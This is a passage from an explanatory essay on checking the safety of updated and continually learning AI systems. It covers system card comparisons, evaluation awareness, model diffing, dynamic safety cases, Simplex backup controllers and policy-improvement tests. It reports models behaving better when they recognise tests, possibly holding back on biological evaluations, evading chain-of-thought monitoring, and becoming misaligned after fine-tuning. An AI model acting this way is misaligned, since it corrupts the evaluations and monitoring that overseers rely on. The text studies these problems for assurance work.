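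None of these triggers would clearly have applied to the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI considered subtle. They apply even less to Anthropic's server faults, which involved no new model to assess. GPT-6.1 Astra was a new model and would have met most of them, but the published reasons for shelving it concern its conduct rather than a threshold of dangerous ability. Developers can run more tests than their frameworks require, as OpenAI evidently does.

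### Fixed test suites

The most direct way to compare two versions is to give both the same questions and examine every difference in their answers, as engineers do in regression testing. OpenAI repeats many tests across releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its card for a modest update, has sections on harmful requests, attempts to get around the model's restrictions (jailbreaks), mental health, invented facts and deception.

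A fair comparison also needs the same settings. Many current models can reason for a shorter or longer time before answering. OpenAI measured how often its Terra models made mistakes on prompts designed to cause errors, and Help Net Security gives figures that imply the following rates:

| | Low reasoning effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16.7% | 4.3% |

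With both versions at the same low effort setting, the new version's error rate was 36.9 percentage points lower than the old version's. It was only 5.6 points lower than the old version's rate at maximum effort. A customer who changed the effort setting along with the model could see a much larger or much smaller improvement than OpenAI reported.

The reasoning setting also limits which regressions a test can reveal. In its card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that setting represents most use, and capability tests at the highest. Those safety tests would miss a safety problem that appeared only after long reasoning.

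Test suites also change, so developers may have to run the old version on the new tests. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on "blocker deception", but the October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have one.

A fixed test can also stop being useful sooner than its makers expect. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

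Twelve successes out of 12 show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 78%. A later version that also succeeded every time would get the same score, even though it could be much more capable. AISI can still compare speed and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than its predecessor. But AISI tested models without the protections against cyberattacks that the public versions have, so it compared the models' abilities and not the products on sale.

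### System cards as reports of a change

System cards often describe a new model by how it differs from an earlier one. This saves readers from comparing long documents, but the choice of earlier model matters. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) but compared the model's honesty and respect for limits with those of GPT-5.6 Terra. Customers switching from Astra need a different comparison from those switching from the older Terra.

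OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A series of comparisons can hide a gradual decline if each version is compared only with the one before it. Developers could guard against this by also comparing each update with the original version, as the FDA asks makers of medical devices to do.

Good cards report regressions in particular categories as well as averages. GPT-6.2's ordinary chat version did better than GPT-6 Sol on harmful requests that combine text and images, except that it did slightly worse on extremism. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it also refused legitimate requests slightly more often in difficult tests.

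Even with good reporting, evaluators may disagree about whether the new version is more dangerous. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some biological tests. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. The evaluators used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. thezvi's best guess is instead that the model recognised some tests and held back.

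### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score understates how often it misbehaves in real use. A comparison between two versions can also be wrong, because the newer one may recognise more tests. If a version misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't recognise a test, but recognises a fraction *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour is *m*(1 − *a*).

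| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test (m) | 10% | 12% |
| Share of tests recognised (a) | 20% | 50% |
| Measured misbehaviour | 8% | 6% |

In this invented example, the new version is worse but appears better. Running more tests of the same kind would make the result more precise, but it would still be wrong.

OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi concludes that similar alignment scores for the two models mean that OpenAI is losing ground. This follows if recognising a test makes the model behave better, but the passages he quotes give no estimate of how much difference recognition made.

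Developers can check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This check may be getting weaker. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

Tests that resemble ordinary work are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-6 Astra's card includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on OpenAI's own programming traffic. Developers could use this method to run two successive versions on the same tasks, although it would share some of the limits of log replay for self-driving cars.

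### Comparing the insides of two models

Researchers can also compare the internal workings of two versions, a method called model diffing. Its advantage is that they don't need to know beforehand which test questions would reveal a difference. As a network processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Certain patterns in these numbers, called features, tend to appear with a recognisable subject or behaviour, such as French text or a refusal.

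In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a tool called a sparse crosscoder, which looks for features in two models at once:

1. Run both models on the same large collection of text and record their activations.
2. Train a separate network to rebuild both sets of activations from one shared list of features. A penalty keeps the number of features active at any moment small.
3. For each feature, measure how strongly it contributes to the old model's activations (d) and to the new model's (d′).
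4. Calculate d′ / (d + d′). A result near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a result near 1 means that it is almost exclusive to the new one.
5. Read the texts that activate the new features most strongly, and work out what they have in common.

The penalty in the second step can create false differences. Suppose a feature contributes 0.9 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. The crosscoder can reduce its penalty by setting the smaller contribution to zero, with little loss of accuracy, which makes the feature look entirely new. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found this error in 2025 when they compared a small Google model before and after its training as a chat assistant. A different way of limiting the active features largely avoided the error. The remaining new features included several related to refusing requests.

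OpenAI researchers used a related method to study emergent misalignment. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that one they associated with a toxic character had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original model caused misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced misbehaviour. These results are stronger evidence than a difference in activity alone because they show the effect of changing the feature.

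Narrow fine-tuning may be unusually easy to detect, however. In another 2025 study, Minder and colleagues found that it left traces in a model's activations even when the model processed unrelated text, and that these traces were clear enough to reveal the subject of the training data. Mixing in ordinary training text largely removed them. A normal update combines many kinds of data, so its effects would probably be harder to interpret from the activations.

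Model diffing also requires access to the weights or activations, so the customers of a hosted model can't use it. For developers, its main use at present is to suggest what to test. If a new feature appeared to concern flattery, for example, a team could write a sycophancy test before release. Finding no suspicious features would be much weaker evidence, because a crosscoder doesn't capture everything in the activations and people may misread what it finds.

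### Dynamic safety cases

Test results and model diffs are useful for safety only if someone connects them to the claims they affect. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose software that helps developers create a safety case and revise it as the model and its use change. They combine arguments that a computer can check with the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 recommends for self-driving cars, and demonstrate this on a template for claims about offensive cyber abilities.

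AISI's Zero Energy results can illustrate the method. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a company network without help, and links the claim to an indicator with a limit of zero successful runs:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeds, so the claim keeps its support.
2. GPT-6 Astra succeeds, so the software marks the claim as false, along with every claim that depends on it, and alerts the people responsible.
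3. They replace the claim with a new one, for example that safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks, and collect new evidence for it.

The old argument relied on a lack of ability and no longer works, so the third step requires people. The new claim also needs different tests, because Zero Energy's results came from models without their public safeguards.

The method needs both a relevant claim and a reliable indicator. OpenAI had no sycophancy indicator in April 2025, so dynamic software would not have raised an alarm about GPT-4o. An indicator based on tests that the model recognises as tests could stay within its limit while the model's behaviour got worse. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument must be correct, and they don't report using the system through a series of real releases.

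Lee and colleagues include model updates and redeployment among their reusable patterns for safety cases, and apply their approach to an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. If the owner of such a system rents the model, it may not know when something has changed and its safety case needs review. It could run a fixed set of old tenders through the system every day and treat any unexplained shift in the scores as a new version, whatever version number the provider gives.

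## What if the system keeps learning while it is in use?

Comparing two versions requires each one to stay the same long enough to test. A system that learns in use keeps changing its weights. If it updates once a second, it goes through 86,400 versions a day. Each change may be tiny, but nobody can test a version before the next one replaces it. By the 3/n rule, a second without a failure shows only that a version fails fewer than about 10,800 times an hour.

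Copies of the system also diverge. If 3,000 cars each learn from their own journeys, the fleet soon has 3,000 different models, and a clean record for one car is weak evidence about the others. To reproduce a failure, engineers need the exact weights the car had at that moment.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a system with fixed weights "learned" and one that changes in use "learning". ACAS X, the newest standard for aircraft collision avoidance, is a learned system whose designers used machine learning to build its risk models.

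A manufacturer can record flight data, retrain a learned system and install the result, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often manufacturers can update. For a system that keeps learning while in use, the FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA's roadmap gives no method for this. The agency treats such systems as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

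Most assurance methods apply only to learned systems, also called frozen models, because test results describe only the model tested. In AMLAS, for instance, the verification team tests one chosen model. The FDA's change plans and the EU AI Act allow later learning, but only if the developer describes the changes in advance.

### A backup controller

One way to allow learning is to limit the harm it can do, whatever the system learns. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor that steps in before the system becomes unsafe. The best-known design is Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers and updating control software on running systems.

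Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, applied the idea to a controller that keeps learning. They tried it on a cart that balances a pole and on a real four-legged robot. Their monitor combines measurements such as position and speed into one number,

V(s) = sᵀPs.

Here s lists how far each measurement is from its target, and the matrix P sets how much each one counts. The system is safe while V is at most 1. Control then passes back and forth as follows:

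1. The learner is in control while V stays below a limit ε, which is less than 1.
2. When V reaches ε, the backup takes over. It runs all the time, so its command is ready immediately.
3. The backup keeps control for a set period, long enough to bring the robot well inside the safe region.
4. The software replaces the learner's unsafe actions in the stored training data with the backup's actions, and the learner takes over again.

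In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the network also retrains while the backup is in control. The monitor switches to the backup as soon as the network's next action would lead to a state from which the backup might not recover.

The gap between ε and 1 gives the backup time to act. Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of the centre of a corridor, and the backup takes over at 0.7 m. The robot is moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, the backup needs 0.2 seconds to respond, and it then slows the robot by 1 m/s every second. The robot travels another

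0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.225 m

before it stops, which is within the 0.3 m that remain. This holds whatever the learner has learned, provided that the monitor also limits the robot's speed. It doesn't hold if the assumptions about the robot are wrong:

| Condition | Distance travelled after 0.7 m | Stays within 1 m? |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.225 m | Yes |
| Sensors add a delay of 0.2 seconds | 0.325 m | No |
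| A wet floor halves the braking | 0.35 m | No |

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that slow perception can invalidate a safety guarantee in this way. In *Real-DRL* (2025), Mao, Cai and Sha, who also worked on the 2024 design, point out that many such systems assume the backup is safe. They doubt this assumption when the real world differs greatly from the backup's physics model. They claim that their newer backup remains safe despite such differences, and they tested it on a real four-legged robot. A research robot with measurable limits on its movement is still a much simpler case than a car in traffic.

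If the guarantee comes from the monitor and the backup, the developer should be able to retrain the learner without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, calls this the promise of the architecture, but argues that nobody has stated precisely when it holds and that it fails under a widely used method of certifying such systems.

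A new learner could cause trouble even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose engineers measured the monitor's errors while the old learner kept the robot in well-lit corridors. If the new learner takes the robot through dark ones, the monitor may miss more hazards than engineers assumed in the safety case. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore calls for checking detection errors, delays and recovery together whenever anyone changes the learner, the monitor or the backup. It also recommends logging both the actions the learner proposed and those the robot carried out, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe learner.

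Simplex is hardest to apply where the learned component handles perception. A monitor for SMIRK would have to establish whether a pedestrian is ahead, which is the learned detector's job. If the monitor relied on the detector's output, it could share the detector's mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger for models that both predict events and evaluate actions, since one error can affect both the prediction and the evaluation. Full braking isn't a safe fallback for SMIRK, because ghost braking is its other hazard.

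### Testing each update before using it

Another approach lets the system learn in the background but tests each update before using it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed a well-known rule for this. It applies to policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and scores each complete run from 0 to 1. The user chooses a minimum average score ρ₋ and an acceptable probability of error δ. The software accepts a new policy π′ only if

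lower bound on the average score of π′ ≥ ρ₋,

where the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ to the estimated score of the initial policy. A new policy then had to be at least as good as the initial one, with 95% confidence.

The software uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. It keeps the test data separate because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the software tested two policies on the same data and could accept either, the probability of error could reach 2δ.

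The recorded runs come from older policies, so the software gives extra weight to runs the new policy would be more likely to produce. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the ten actions in a run, that run gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few such runs can dominate the result, so evaluating a policy that differs greatly from the old one takes much more data. As with log replay, the old runs can't show what would happen after an action the old policy never took.

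A case without such weighting is easier to follow. Suppose the old policy scores 0.80, and the new one averages 0.83 in simulated test runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With δ at 5% and n runs, the lower bound is about

0.83 − 1.645 × 0.20 / √n.

After 100 runs the bound is 0.797, so the software keeps the old policy. After 400 runs the bound is 0.814, so the software accepts the new one.

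This treats the old score as exact. If it also comes from 400 runs with the same spread, the true score could be higher than 0.80. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses a stricter rule, under which the new policy's lower bound must exceed the old policy's upper bound. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) calculates a lower bound on the improvement itself and reduces the allowed error to account for repeated tests. The same results can pass or fail depending on the rule:

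| Rule, with 400 runs of each policy | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New lower bound must reach 0.80 | 0.814 | Accept |
| New lower bound must exceed old upper bound | 0.814 against 0.816 | Keep the old policy |
| Lower bound on the improvement must exceed zero | +0.007 | Accept |
| The same, with the 5% error shared among five tests | −0.003 | Keep the old policy |

A system that keeps learning will repeat the test many times. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k updates was at most 2δ, however large k was. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With 20 updates and δ at 5%, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent and all 20 candidates were bad, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%.

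The solution is to make each test stricter. To keep the total risk at 5% over a year of daily updates, δ has to be 0.05 / 365, or about 0.014%. The new policy in the example would then need about 590 test runs to pass instead of about 120. This is feasible in a simulator, but a car can't do hundreds of real runs of a new policy every day before adopting it.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a simple navigation task, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, and the choice of online advertisements using real company data. The software accepted a policy worse than the minimum in fewer than 0.6% of cases in the hill-climbing task, well below the 5% allowed, and never in the other two. These experiments used a version of the method that keeps its old test data, but the main proof covers a version that discards the data after each accepted update. Reusing the data lets old test results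 influence later candidates, a bias that Thomas and colleagues consider small.

The guarantee also assumes that the environment doesn't change, which is an awkward assumption for a system that learns in order to keep up with change. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only approximate when the environment does change. In their paper, "safe" also means only that the average score is high enough, so a policy could pass while becoming more dangerous to road workers. A test of average accuracy has the same weakness.

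*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the same rule to a driving policy and predicts that performance will rise with every accepted update. The correction to the error limit makes that rise less certain over many updates, even if each test is sound.

At a US Navy research centre, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues tried a similar arrangement for image recognition (*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, 2023). Their software keeps one set of weights in use while it trains another. It switches to the new weights only if they meet the requirements and the current ones either fail them or perform worse. A human supervisor must also approve the switch, unless someone has turned that step off. Such checks turn continuous learning back into a series of versions, so each change still has to be assessed, and more often.

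### Distance from an approved baseline

A series of acceptable updates can still add up to an unacceptable change. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose measuring how far a system has moved from the state that its certifier approved. They call this distance the delta, so their term refers to a fixed baseline and not to the previous version. If S(t) is the state of the system at time t and B is the approved region, then

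Δ(t) = d(S(t), B),

which is the distance from S(t) to the nearest point in B. It is zero while the system stays inside the region. A system that keeps learning would have a range of changes approved in advance, much like the FDA's plans.

Eide and Holt divide the distance into four parts: the model's behaviour, its scores on their own benchmark, its performance at work, and the environment. If one of the first three grows too large, the operator restricts the system, tests it again or suspends it. The software can automatically narrow what the system may do, but only people can widen it, because a better score may reflect easier tasks. Restricting a system doesn't always mean stopping it, since a robot that stops while lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair could cause the harm that the rules should prevent.

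ARC-2 is an untested proposal. Eide and Holt report no simulations or error rates, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully specified how to calculate the distance Δ. In practice, Δ would be a collection of indirect measurements instead of a single number. Eide and Holt both work for Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems.

Choosing the distance is the difficult part, because equal distances can have very different effects. In the invented two-weight detector, both weights start at 0.40 and the detector reports a pedestrian at a score of 0.5:

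| New weights (uprightness, size) | Distance from the old weights | Adult's score | Bollard's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Both updates move the weights equally far, and the detector still finds the adult after either one, though the first update also makes it report the bollard. Measuring behaviour instead of weights avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which inputs the team uses.

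Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed certified ranges of weights, which are a more precise kind of approved region. These ranges could cover continuous learning without a new test after each update, but only for the certified examples and, so far, only in small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

### Frozen models in a changing world

None of these works reports a safety-critical system whose model learns while in service. The four-legged robots belong to research laboratories. The Navy group eventually wants to track activity on aircraft carrier decks, but it tested its prototype on small pictures of handwritten digits.

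The strongest argument for learning in use is that drift can make a frozen model unsafe. Goodman and colleagues trained a classifier on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It was right every time on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of the time at 90 to 120 degrees. Eide and Holt argue that if the environment changes enough, even an exact match to the approved baseline no longer shows that the system is safe. They propose certifying the system again or redefining where it may operate.

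Defenders of frozen models can reply that developers can still update them regularly. Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians at release, and drift adds half a percentage point a month. If each update restores the original rate, the detector misses up to 9% with yearly updates and up to 3.5% with monthly ones. Learning in use could improve on monthly updates by at most half a percentage point, and it would introduce changes that nobody had checked.

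Learning in use is therefore most valuable when conditions change faster than a team can test and release an update, for example when a robot walks into freezing rain. The evidence that it helps in such cases is weak. In the Navy group's experiments, retraining kept accuracy higher when the digits rotated slowly but made little difference when they rotated quickly. The paper gives overlapping rotation speeds for the two trials, so it doesn't show how fast is too fast. The software also added images to its training data when it was confident about their labels, so it could train on a wrong label it was confident about. A backup controller may not help either, because a sudden change in conditions can also make its physics model wrong.
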